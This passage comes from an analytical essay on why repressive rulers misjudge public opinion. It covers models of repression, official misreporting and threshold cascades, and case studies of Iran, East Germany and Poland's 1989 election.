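| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the limit on repression is 0.5, a ruler without elections stops at 0.29, the highest level at which the opposition still believes public displays of support. More repression would invite challenges while mobilization still took a lot of resources. An election victory restores the opposition's belief, so the ruler can repress more. If the limit is 0.66, a ruler without elections represses as much as possible and relies on force, while elections let the ruler survive with fewer resources and less repression. At 0.9, force takes so few resources that elections make no difference.

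The abstract of the journal version, which Gehlbach and colleagues published in 2026, mentions only that elections can allow more repression. In the model, elections can lead to more or less repression, depending on how easily a ruler can build a repressive state. Nobody has measured how easily real governments can do this.

The election works only if the opposition believes the ruler won't change the result afterwards. In a similar model, Egorov and Sonin calculate how much tampering the public will tolerate. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that their leader is strong, and want to keep the leader only if that chance is at least 50%. If the chance of secret tampering exceeds 43%, official good news won't persuade them to keep the leader.

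An experiment with 1,603 Russian voters suggests that this is a real obstacle. In the experiment, described in FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?*, participants judged a hypothetical government formed after an election. Compared with hearing nothing, hearing that turnout was 66% raised trust by 0.68 points on a ten-point scale, and hearing that it was 38% lowered trust by 0.77 points. Only supporters of the ruling party changed their views, while opposition supporters and people who thought that vote counts were often irregular did not.

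In the Gehlbach model, the opposition's beliefs are what matter, so this finding counts against the model but doesn't refute it. The researchers asked whether people trusted the government, not how many others they thought supported it. An opponent could distrust the government as much as before and still conclude from a high turnout that a revolt would fail.

### When officials hide the truth

Officials who hide complaints or failures also mislead a ruler, separately from frightened citizens. A ruler may even have reasons to choose officials who are bad at judging what is going on. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a lieutenant has to tell serious plots from hopeless ones. A competent lieutenant saves the ruler from preparing for every rumour, but can also tell when betraying the ruler is likely to succeed, and the ruler can punish a traitor only if the plot fails.

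An insecure ruler may prefer a less competent lieutenant, who needs a larger bribe to join a plot. Suppose that half of all plots are hopeless. A lieutenant who recognises 90% of the hopeless ones will join a plot that looks serious for any bribe worth more than a tenth of the punishment for failure. One who recognises only 20% needs a bribe worth more than eight-tenths of the punishment. The survey cites evidence that the Cultural Revolution in China removed the most competent members of the elite. In this argument insecurity causes ignorance, the reverse of Wintrobe's.

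The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze models how officials' reports get worse over time, in a 2024 paper that shares its title with Wintrobe's chapter, *The Dictator's Dilemma*. A ruler sets a target, such as a grain harvest. The gap between real output and the target is *v*, which is negative when output falls short, and *e* is the distortion that officials add. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and tries to correct it:

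change in v = −α(v − e) + random shocks

change in e = −k × g(e, v)

If output is 10 million tons below target and officials hide 9 million, the ruler sees a shortfall of 1 million and makes only a tenth of the correction needed. The speed of correction, α, is 0.5 a month, so orders take about two months to have an effect. The speed at which reports deteriorate, *k*, is 0.05 a month, a value Putkaradze bases on how long democracies usually let leaders serve, not on measurements from any dictatorship. (This *k* is unrelated to the cost of challenging in the Gehlbach model.) The function *g* at first grows with the size of the gap. It is never negative, so officials never reduce their lies, since admitting to an earlier exaggeration would make them look incompetent or worse.

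In simulations that start with honest officials, the gap shrinks about tenfold in the first year or so. Random shocks then push output below the target, and within about 12 years the gap is several times its original size. Putkaradze says that the ruler sees a reasonable but imperfect performance during this time, but the equations imply that once the decline begins, officials exaggerate by slightly more than the real shortfall, so the ruler on average sees a small surplus. With these values, a shortfall of 10 million tons would initially look like a surplus of about 0.9 million. The ruler then eases off, and output falls further. The model assumes that rulers relax when reported output exceeds the target, which not all of them would do.

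Consulting ten advisers instead of one did not prevent the decline, because they all distorted their reports in the same direction. Letting officials withdraw small lies while output was close to the target usually kept the system stable, although a run of large shocks could still upset it. The prediction of inevitable decline therefore depends heavily on the assumption that officials never correct themselves.

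Putkaradze compares the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, a period that includes the famine of 1932–33. The data are the differences between official harvest figures and lower Western estimates, typically around 10 million tons on a harvest of roughly 65 million. Putkaradze chose two of the model's values to fit these differences and calculated the size of the random shocks from the variation that remained. The match therefore shows that the model can describe the data, but it isn't a successful prediction.

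The comparison also treats the official figure as the target and the gap between it and the Western estimate as the real shortfall. It includes no separate record of what officials privately told Joseph Stalin, so the published figures might have misled the public while Stalin knew the true ones. Putkaradze cites historical research that used Stalin's writings from the famine years to argue that he didn't know the true numbers, and this is better evidence of his ignorance than the fitted curve.

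### How often mistakes bring rulers down

Treisman examined democratizations between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions that together covered 270 episodes. Depending on the definition, rulers' mistakes probably or very probably contributed to 67% to 85% of the democratizations. Mishandled elections or referendums, including votes that overconfident rulers did not have to call, contributed to 19% to 27%.

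These figures seem to support Wintrobe, but not all the mistakes came from ignorance. The totals include both what Treisman calls mistakes of information, in which a ruler has false or vague beliefs, and mistakes of calculation, in which the ruler knows the facts but chooses badly. Some rulers also heard about discontent despite repression and ignored good advice. In 1848 the French politician Adolphe Thiers pleaded with King Louis-Philippe to give the vote to another 50,000 or 100,000 people, but the king refused. When ministers in Mali warned Moussa Traoré of unrest, he accused them of "panicking for nothing".

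Too much force was a more common mistake than too little. Excessive or badly aimed repression contributed to 16% to 29% of the democratizations, while too little repression, surveillance or censorship contributed to 10% to 15%. In the Gehlbach model, unnecessary mobilization only wastes money. If such mobilization can also provoke a revolt, very repressive rulers are less safe than the model implies.

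Treisman studied only cases that ended in democratization, so his results can't show how many ignorant rulers stayed in power, and he makes no general causal claims. Coups, which often replace one dictator with another, are the greater danger. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Most of these rulers would have benefited more from knowing what their generals and ministers thought than from knowing what the public thought.

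### Repressive regimes that last for decades

One objection to Wintrobe is that some very repressive rulers stay in power for decades. Stalin and Mao Zedong both ruled until they died. Their survival is strong evidence against the claim that more repression always makes a ruler less secure. The Gehlbach model fits these cases better, because a ruler who can mobilize easily doesn't need to know whether public support is sincere.

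But long survival doesn't show that a ruler is well informed, because ignorance can be disastrous for a country without endangering the person who governs it. The Soviet and Chinese famines killed millions of people, yet neither country's ruler lost power. Egorov and Sonin attribute the famines to gross mismanagement and disregard for human life, and suggest that choosing loyal officials over competent ones was partly responsible.

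Some long-serving rulers fall after their governments deteriorate. Gilli and Li (2021) describe dictators in Iran, Zimbabwe and Egypt who began with firm control and progressive policies, became inefficient, corrupt and repressive, and finally lost power. Gilli and Li acknowledge that many other factors were involved in each case. The three examples leave out rulers like Mao, who stayed in power although their policies failed badly.

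Comparing how long regimes last can't easily show whether repression makes rulers less secure. Rulers who face more opposition have more reason to repress, so if repressive regimes fell sooner, the cause might be the opposition rather than the repression. A fair test would compare equally unpopular rulers who used different amounts of repression, but repression itself makes their popularity hard to measure. Even a long period of calm is weak evidence that a ruler is safe. Hosni Mubarak had governed Egypt since 1981, yet the day before he lost power in February 2011 he still appeared unaware of how unpopular he was, according to Egorov and Sonin.

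## How hidden opposition can turn into sudden collapse

Open opposition can spread within weeks from a handful of people to most of a country, even if few people have changed their private opinions. Someone who would never protest alone may join a crowd of thousands, and by joining makes the crowd safer for someone more cautious.

### How one person can tip a crowd

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) set out the standard model of this process. It applies to any choice between two options, such as whether to join a riot, in which the risks and rewards depend on how many others have joined. A person's *threshold* is the share of the group that must join before that person does. People with more to lose from arrest tend to have higher thresholds.

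In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others have. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

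A group of ten shows the same effect in the other direction. The two rows below differ only in one person's threshold, which falls from 20% to 10%.

| | Thresholds (%) | Open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| After | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |

Before the change, one person opposes the government openly, and the next two will each join only when there are two open opponents. Afterwards, the person at 10% joins, which brings opposition to 20% and satisfies the person at 20%, and the cascade continues until everyone but the most loyal person has joined. The average threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%. If instead the person at 80% had become so angry that their threshold fell to 30%, the average would have dropped by five points, but a monitor would still have counted one dissident.

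The effect doesn't require specially chosen thresholds. If *F(r)* is the share of people whose thresholds are *r* or lower, then participation at one moment determines participation at the next:

next r = F(current r)

The process stops when *F(r)* equals *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As the thresholds became more spread out, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about 6. When the standard deviation reached about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, though the average threshold was still 25.

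Chance also affects who is present. Suppose each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of zero. There is a further 14% chance that exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1%. About half of all crowds produce no more than one rioter, while others may riot in large numbers. A city can therefore have a quiet week and then a violent one without any change in its mood.

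Friendships can change when someone joins. If people give friends twice as much weight as strangers, someone with a threshold of 50% may join when only 48 of 100 people have, provided that 15 of that person's 20 friends are among them, because the person then perceives the share as 52.5%. But friendships can also keep the next person in line from joining, if that person gives extra weight to friends who haven't joined. When Granovetter and colleagues added friendships to the original crowd of 100, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter.

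### Expected and actual opposition

The people in the square can see who has joined. Under a repressive government they often have to guess, and those around them have reasons to mislead them. Kuran's 1989 model of revolution, in which each person weighs reputation against integrity, therefore makes actual opposition depend on expected opposition:

S = g(x(Se))

- *Se* is the share of the population that people expect to oppose the government openly.
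- *x(Se)*, the threshold function, converts that expectation into a cutoff on the scale of private preferences, which runs from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition). People above the cutoff oppose the government openly. The cutoff falls as *Se* rises, because a larger movement rewards its members better.
- *g(x)* is the share of the population whose private preferences lie above a cutoff *x*.
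- *S* is the share that ends up opposing the government openly.

Kuran weights people by their influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a small but powerful group can carry out a revolution. The situation is in equilibrium when actual opposition equals expected opposition, because people then have no reason to revise their expectations. In one of his examples, people expect 70% to oppose the government, and at that level those with private preferences above 0.5 openly oppose it. Only 20% have preferences that high, so actual opposition is 20%. People then lower their expectations, more of them stop opposing the government openly, and open opposition eventually falls to zero.

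In an invented population of 100, the result can depend on the starting point. As in the earlier example of individual choice, the reputational reward for joining a side equals the share of people on it, so the cutoff is 1 − *Se*. Ten people have a private preference of 0.8, 30 have 0.7, 50 have 0.6, and 10 loyalists have 0. Anyone exactly at the cutoff joins the opposition.

| Expected opposition | Who opposes openly | Actual opposition | What happens next |
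|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody | 0% | Nothing changes |
| 25% | The 10 at 0.8 | 10% | Expectations fall, and opposition returns to 0% |
| 30% | The 40 at 0.7 or above | 40% | The 50 at 0.6 join, and opposition reaches 90% |
| 90% | Everyone except the loyalists | 90% | Nothing changes |

Opposition levels of 0% and 90% are both *stable equilibria*, because small changes in expectations fade and people return to what they were doing. The tipping point between them is 30%. If opinions varied smoothly instead of in four blocks, the tipping point would be an *unstable equilibrium*. People who expected exactly that level of opposition would be right, but a slightly higher expectation would lead to mass opposition and a slightly lower one to silence.

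### Why discontent can grow unseen

In a secret ballot, 90 of these 100 people would vote against the government, yet nobody opposes it openly. Suppose that the 50 people now at 0.6 were at 0.4 a year ago. The government would then have won a secret ballot by 60 votes to 40, and a rumour that 30% of people were about to protest would have brought out only 40%. Over the year the government lost 50 of its 60 private supporters and became far more vulnerable, while open opposition stayed at zero.

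Kuran concludes that private discontent can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself. In one of his cases, 20% of the population prefers the opposition as strongly as the scale allows, yet nobody takes the lead. A rise in expected opposition can start a revolution, but only once enough people are discontented. A change in rewards and punishments, which moves the cutoff, can both prepare a revolution and start one.

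The claim about discontent holds only if even the angriest people stay quiet when nobody else is protesting. In the group of ten, one person always opposes the government, so the cascade could start if a second person grew angrier and their threshold fell from 20% to 10%. A few permanent dissidents therefore make a regime more sensitive to changes in private opinion, even if they attract no followers for years.

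Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 as evidence that hardship doesn't automatically lead to revolt. The study found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. This result fits the model, but there are other possible explanations. For example, poor and hungry people may lack the means to organise.

Reform can be dangerous for an unpopular government, because relaxing repression reduces the penalty for joining the opposition and so lowers the cutoff. The danger depends on private opinion. In another of Kuran's cases, the cutoff falls dramatically but few people are discontented, so open opposition rises from zero to only 5%.

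Opposition leaders can influence all three parts of the formula by publicising hidden discontent to raise expectations, persuading people that the existing order is wrong, and offering rewards for joining or threatening those who don't. Kuran compares such a leader to an entrepreneur with a new product, who needs only to sense that a market exists and learns its size from sales. Once the change is under way, the government is unlikely to save itself by adopting the opposition's programme, because its factions could not agree quickly enough and few people would believe it was sincere.

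### Measuring revolutionary potential

A society can be close to a cascade without showing it. Kuran proposes a measure of *revolutionary potential*:

potential = (change in opposition if a revolution succeeds − jump in expectations needed to start it) / largest possible change

In his examples the largest possible change is 1, so the measure equals the difference between the other two numbers. The table shows a society in which nobody openly opposes the government at any stage.

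| What has changed | Expected opposition needed to start a cascade | Where opposition would settle | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No cascade possible | 0 | 0 |
| Private discontent grows | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The opposition also rewards its supporters better | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Private discontent grows again | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |

In the second row, opposition would settle at 80% once people expected half the population to oppose the government, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the third row, an expected 20% is enough to bring out everyone, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Someone watching the streets would see no difference between the four rows.

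The measure isn't the probability of a revolution. A society with a potential of 0.8 may stay calm for decades if nothing makes people expect 20% opposition, while one with a potential of 0.3 may erupt after an unusually large shock. The subtraction can also give different situations the same score. A society that needs a jump of 0.1 to reach 40% opposition scores 0.3, like the one in the second row, but its shift would be too small to count as a revolution, because Kuran requires a shift of more than 0.5.

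Kuran notes that announcing a high potential for revolution might start one, because people would learn how many others are discontented, or might lead the government to act in time to prevent it. An unpopular government therefore has a practical reason to keep accurate polls secret, as the Czechoslovak authorities did.

### Why cascades are rare

Researchers who turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation gave each simulated citizen a limited *zone of knowledge*, the part of the population whose behaviour that citizen could see. Kuran's theory had left this unspecified. With this and other refinements, the simulation produced cascades that were rare but sweeping, much like those in real politics. The probability of a cascade depended crucially on what people knew about everyone else's behaviour. The *early followers* are the people who join soon after the first dissidents, and how far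 they could see mattered considerably more than how much influence the first dissidents had.

The number of people someone watches can affect when they join a protest. Someone who will join once 10% of the people they watch are protesting needs to see only one protester if they watch ten neighbours, but 100 if they watch 1,000 people. When protesters are very scarce, however, most people who watch only ten neighbours see none. Watching few people can therefore help a protest catch on in one street but keep people in the next street from learning about it.

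Such results depend partly on how the programmer connects the simulated people. *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (2012) calls a network model "an input to the theory, not an output". The simulations show that Kuran's mechanism can produce rare, sweeping cascades. They are weaker evidence that early followers matter most in any real country, because nobody has mapped who watches whom there.

Most threshold models also assume that people act exactly when their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability:

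p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

*T* is a person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already taking part, and *m* sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 25% has about a 0.7% chance of taking part in a given round when nobody else is, and a 50% chance when 25% of people are. People can also drop out.

More randomness in individual behaviour often made crowds easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 people at the spread where Granovetter's bell curve tips. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups joined almost completely, and the cascades in the rest failed. With a little randomness, participation reached 100% in virtually every group within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and filled the gap that had stalled the cascade. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, but groups of 10 stayed hard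 to predict. Random actions also started some cascades in groups with too few natural instigators, and never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded.

These results weaken the idea that one missing person can save a regime. In a country of millions, somebody else will probably act in that person's place. But the simulations allow time for this to happen by chance, and people who act early suffer nothing for it. A real government can arrest them before anyone follows, and the arrests may raise everyone else's thresholds. The greater predictability also wouldn't help a monitor much, since predicting the outcome would still require knowing the average threshold and how widely thresholds vary.

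### Why collapse looks inevitable afterwards

After a revolution, people are under pressure to hide support for the old government rather than opposition to it. Those who joined the revolution while privately preferring the old government have good reason to exaggerate how early they lost faith in it and how much they risked to bring it down. Anyone who interviews them will hear about more opposition than there was. Kuran points out that, similarly, more people claim to have voted for the winner of an ordinary election than actually did.

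The new government therefore finds it as hard as the old one did to judge how many of its supporters are sincere. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often repress people who took part in the revolution. These governments have just seen how quickly apparent support can vanish, and they suspect that some of their own could vanish too.

Historians can also mislead themselves through two mental shortcuts, which Kuran takes from psychological research. Under the *availability heuristic*, people rely on the information that comes to mind most easily, and after a revolution, earlier strikes and complaints become easier to notice. Marxist historians, for example, pointed to the many strikes in the decades before Russia's 1917 revolution but tended to overlook how many fewer took place in the last of those decades than in the one before. Under the *representativeness heuristic*,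 people expect causes to resemble their effects, so an economic transformation seems large enough to explain a great upheaval, while a ruler's blunder or a run of coincidences seems too trivial.

Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't remove it. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and a colleague, people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated what they had known beforehand and what others could have known. Training reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for relying almost entirely on documents written before 1789, whose authors could not have adjusted their stories to fit the outcome. Such documents avoid hindsight, but they still contain whatever their authors falsified out of fear at the time.

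When a government falls, some of the people who turned against it may have been content until the final weeks, and others may have joined the opposition without ever preferring it. Theories of hidden opposition can miss this, because it is easy to conclude after the fall that the people had always hated their government.

### What the theory can predict

The abstract of *Now out of Never* predicts that political revolutions will continue to catch the world by surprise. The theory also implies that a minor event can have enormous consequences and that similar countries can have very different fates, but it gives no dates. *Introduction to Activism*, a blog post about that 1991 article, quotes its definition of a revolutionary threshold as the point where the external cost of joining the opposition drops below the internal cost of preference falsification. An outsider can't observe either cost.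 Even a perfect list experiment would show only how many people privately oppose the government, not how many others would have to join the opposition before each of them did.

This leads to the charge that no evidence could refute the theory. If a government falls, the theory's defenders can infer that thresholds were low enough for a cascade, and if it survives, that they were too high. The theory's prediction that revolutions will keep surprising people is also hard to test. Kuran's 1989 article deals only with unanticipated revolutions, so a revolution that everyone saw coming would fall outside its subject rather than count against it. A long run of revolutions that observers correctly forecast in detail would make the prediction look wrong, but a single surprise does little to confirm it, because the surprise might come from careless observers or a secret plot rather than falsified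 preferences.

In 1989, Kuran was fairly hopeful that work at the Allensbach Institute, Noelle-Neumann's polling organisation, might soon make it possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He restated the less hopeful view in the title of a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995), written for a symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*. The two positions are compatible if better data can show that a society is vulnerable but can't identify the event that will set off the cascade.

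Parts of the theory are easier to test than its forecasts. It requires that many people opposed the government privately before they did so openly. Confidential surveys or secret ballots from before a revolution could show that they didn't, and that opinion changed at the same time as behaviour. The theory also requires people to respond to one another. Granovetter gives Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They act at the same time, but they are responding to the rain, not to each other. If most citizens would protest once bread reached a certain price, whatever others did, nearly all thresholds would be 0% or 100%, and the model would not explain the protests.

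The model also leaves out how radical each person's demands are, because everyone in it either opposes the government or doesn't. It can't distinguish Iran's revolution, where fierce opponents moved first and moderates joined later, from the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which began moderately and became more radical. One possible reason for the difference comes from the model by Daymude and colleagues, in which uniform punishment silences moderates first, while proportional punishment lets mild criticism through.

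Researchers have come closer to measuring thresholds outside politics than within it. Granovetter describes a 1977 test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. The order in which women adopted it gave a rough index of their thresholds. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds related to women's characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model predicted worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, and many of those predictions were nearly perfect. However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began, which makes the success less impressive. A similar test for revolutions would need records of who joined and when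 from many comparable uprisings, including those that failed after only a few people joined.

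## What unexpected revolutions and elections show

A government may fail to see an upheaval coming because people hid their opposition, because they did not yet oppose the government, or because officials had the evidence and ignored it. Only the first involves preference falsification. Telling these explanations apart requires some record of what people privately thought beforehand, and that record is much better for some famous cases than for others.

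### Iran, 1978–79

According to Kuran, a CIA study in September 1977, sixteen months before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left Iran for good, found the country to be an island of stability with a very secure ruler. Demonstrations had already begun, but the agency thought the police could deal with them. In June 1978, the Shah and the leaders of Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, still believed that the protesters were a fanatical fringe. The Soviet Union supported the Shah until his last few weeks in power.

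Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, did not expect it to succeed either. In public he insisted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. In December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Khomeini was hiding his doubts about the movement's chances, not his wishes, so this isn't preference falsification. But his public confidence may have helped the revolution by leading other people to expect more opposition.

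Kuran gives several examples of hidden dissent in Iran. When the Shah formed a new party, Rastakhiz, four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join, though many privately resented it. Some senior officials criticised the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Clerics who later became prominent restrained their criticism until the eve of the revolution, and some worked for organisations linked to the government.

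These examples mostly concern the elite, and we know what people privately felt about Rastakhiz from accounts published after the Shah fell, when it was prudent to claim to have disliked him early on.

In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman argues instead that many Iranians made up their minds as the protests grew and an alternative to the Shah began to look viable, so they had no settled wish for a revolution to hide beforehand. Kuran's evidence is consistent with this, since he credits Khomeini with persuading Iranians of almost every kind that an Islamic government would serve them better. The poor thought Khomeini was promising redistribution, and Marxists thought he was a democrat who would let them prepare their own revolution. Someone he won over in the autumn of 1978 had no dissent to hide in 1977, so even a perfectly private survey that year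 would not have counted that person as an opponent.

A secret ballot in 1977 could have tested the two accounts. Kuran's implies a large vote against the Shah, and Kurzman's a smaller one. The timing of the revolution is consistent with both. Kuran argues that it broke out largely because the Shah eased repression. Hoping to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. Greater freedom would have let people reveal old grievances, but it would also have let critics persuade people who had none.

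### East Germany, 1989

East Germany's government announced that 98.85% of voters had backed its candidates in the local elections of May 1989. That autumn, the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. In the first free parliamentary election, in March 1990, the ruling party's successor won 16.4% of the vote.

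Kuran's 1991 article cites an Allensbach Institute survey that asked East Germans, four months after the Berlin Wall fell, whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said they were completely surprised. Because of hindsight bias, the true share who were surprised may have been higher. But the question was about a peaceful revolution, so someone who had known that the government was unpopular could still have been surprised that it didn't shoot.

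The political economist Susanne Lohmann studied the Leipzig marches in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). In Lohmann's theory, marching is risky, so people can judge from the size of a crowd how widespread discontent is. They learn more when the marchers are ordinary citizens, because known dissidents would have marched anyway. In Kuran's model, a growing crowd mainly makes joining safer and more rewarding. In Lohmann's, it also changes what people believe about the government, so a citizen who had thought conditions tolerable may turn against the government on seeing that so many others disagree.

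The attendance figures fit both theories, but other changes at the time could also have brought people out. Hungary had opened its border with Austria in September, which let thousands of East Germans leave, and on 9 October the security forces in Leipzig did not fire.

### What Poland's rulers agreed to

The evidence from Poland is much better, because pollsters asked people how they would vote and a secret ballot followed within weeks. In February 1989 the government opened talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had suppressed under martial law in December 1981. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, party reformers wanted the opposition to share responsibility for painful economic measures and thought that negotiating would tame it more than strengthen it.

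The two sides agreed on an election in June. Codogni (2011), in *Anatomia klęski*, a study based largely on party archives, sets out the rules. They divided 560 seats as follows:

| Seats | Number | Who could compete |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 100 | Anyone |
| Sejm (lower house), open seats | 161 | Candidates without a party |
| Sejm, reserved district seats | 264 | 156 for the Communist Party, 108 for its allies |
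| Sejm, national list | 35 | 35 candidates from the party and its allies, unopposed |

Solidarity could therefore win at most 35% of the Sejm. In the districts, voters crossed out every name but one, and there was a second round if nobody won a majority. On the national list, a candidate needed the approval of half the voters nationwide, and there was no second round. The list included the prime minister and the ministers of defence and the interior. The party ran them unopposed, which gave voters a way to reject its leaders by name.

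### The polls that the party had

The party had plenty of data. It received these results in May from the two main polling centres, CBOS and OBOP:

| Poll | Government side | Opposition | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOS, for the Politburo meeting of 23 May | 15% | about 40% | 45% |
| OBOP, 2 May | 23–25% | 45% | 30% |
| OBOP, 23 May | 23–25% | 55% | 21% |

Even among Communist Party members, only 34% in the CBOS poll intended to vote for the government side, and 17% planned to vote for Solidarity.

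CBOS also surveyed 10,074 people to forecast the Senate. It predicted that the first round would fill only 55 seats, 40 with opposition candidates and 15 with the government's. The government side was splitting its vote among 416 Senate candidates, more than four for every seat. CBOS predicted that the government side would win 33 seats in the first round, instead of 15, if it ran one candidate per seat. A smaller poll for a French newspaper predicted that Solidarity would win at least 90% of the Senate. The newspaper didn't believe the result and reported that Solidarity would get two-thirds of the vote.

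Codogni finds that the central leadership knew all these polls well and still expected a good result. On 30 May, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, told a closed meeting that winning 51–60% of the Senate would be good, 41–49% bad and anything below 40% very bad. Three officials described a "defeat" in a strategy paper, in which the opposition took more than 70% of the Senate and 35% of the Sejm, but they thought this unlikely and decided not to consider it further.

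The voters went beyond that scenario. According to the Institute of National Remembrance's *The elections of 4 June 1989* (2020), Solidarity won 160 of the 161 open Sejm seats and 92 Senate seats in the first round. Only two of the 35 candidates on the national list were elected. With Solidarity's consent, the authorities changed the law on 12 June so that voters could fill the other 33 seats in the second round. After that round, Solidarity held all the open Sejm seats and 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

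### Why they did not believe the polls

The leaders put their hopes in undecided voters, whom party documents called the silent middle. Janusz Reykowski, the psychologist who designed the campaign, assumed that these voters would tire of Solidarity's propaganda and side with whoever was loudest at the end, so the party saved its main effort for the last week. Based on the CBOS figures, the government side needed nearly four-fifths of the undecided to reach half the vote. But the OBOP polls showed them moving towards the opposition, whose share rose by 10 points between 2 and 23 May while the undecided share fell by 9.

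Reports from local party committees made things worse. The committees sent nothing alarming in April and May, and Codogni judges that what they did send was often untrue or too optimistic. One candidate's meeting was abandoned because only two people came, while about 200 attended Solidarity's meeting in the same place a week later. The committees didn't admit until the last days before the vote that many party members felt helpless and didn't believe they could win.

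Some people had given clear warnings. In an interview in *Negotiating the Transition in Poland* (Feffer, 2015), Reykowski recalled that a retired history professor with a long career in the party apparatus had brought him a document predicting complete defeat in free elections. Reykowski sent it to Jaruzelski. Reykowski also commissioned a plan for proportional representation, which gives each side a share of seats close to its share of votes, and presented it to Jaruzelski and a handful of others. They rejected it, saying that the situation wasn't so bad, that the party apparatus would find the rules too complicated and that Solidarity had no organisation outside the big towns. Reykowski's colleagues also assured him that the Church would stay out of the campaign, but its parishes supplied the rural network that Solidarity lacked.

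Reykowski told Feffer that there had been good reason to expect at least 30% support. Excluding the undecided, the government side had close to that in the polls, with 27% in the CBOS poll and about 30% in OBOP's last one. His estimate was more realistic than Jaruzelski's hopes for the Senate, because a side with 30% of the vote in every district wins no seats under majority rule.

### Whether another electoral law would have saved the party

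In *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, Kaminski (1999) argues that the party agreed to the election because it overestimated its popularity. He also argues that a different voting system, the single transferable vote, would have been acceptable to both sides and critically better for the communists. Under that system, voters rank the candidates in a district with several seats, and votes that a candidate can't use pass to the voter's next choice. In a district with four seats, a candidate needs just over a fifth of the votes to win. A party with 30% would therefore win at least one seat, provided its supporters ranked its candidates first.

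Kaminski may be right that the party could have accepted the single transferable vote, but by Reykowski's account, it refused when he proposed a related system. Leaders who expect to win more votes than their opponents have little reason to want a proportional system, because majority rule would exaggerate their lead. If Jaruzelski and his colleagues really thought they could win half the Senate, they would have seen no need for a proportional system, even though overestimating their support was what made one so valuable to them.

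A better result in the Senate might not have kept the party in power either. The party itself held only 173 of the 460 seats in the Sejm and relied on smaller parties that had always voted with it. After the election, members of these parties began to talk of refusing to support a communist prime minister. The two largest allies had 103 seats, which together with Solidarity's 161 made a majority of 264. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a journalist and Solidarity adviser, became prime minister. The polls had contained a warning about this too, since 48% of members of the larger ally, the peasant party, planned to vote for Solidarity and only 16% for the government side. More communist senators might have made the allies less eager to leave, but the allies and Solidarity would still have had enough seats in the Sejm for a majority.

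### Whether Poles had been hiding their views

Poles had not hidden their dislike of the party very well. In a December 1988 survey of 1,200 people in seven Warsaw enterprises, 6.8% expressed trust in the party (Mason 1992, *Public opinion in Poland's transition to market economy*). In November 1987 the government lost a referendum on its economic reforms because too few people voted. Official turnout in the June 1988 local elections was 55%, which Przystanek Historia's *Łabędzi śpiew polskiego komunizmu* describes as the lowest recorded under communist rule. Independent observers thought the true figure was lower.

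Support for Solidarity is harder to interpret. Mason puts it at over 90% in 1981, 11–13% in 1984 and 1985, 25% in 1988 and 75% in March 1989. Fear could explain some of the slump, since expressing confidence in a banned union was riskier than expressing distrust of the party. But trust in almost every institution, official and unofficial, fell over the same years, and fear would not lead people to say they trusted the government less. Mason attributes the slump to apathy after martial law, and the recovery to failed economic reforms, a younger generation of strikers and Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene. On this reading, rejection of the party was long-standing and visible, but belief in Solidarity as an alternative largely returned within about a year.

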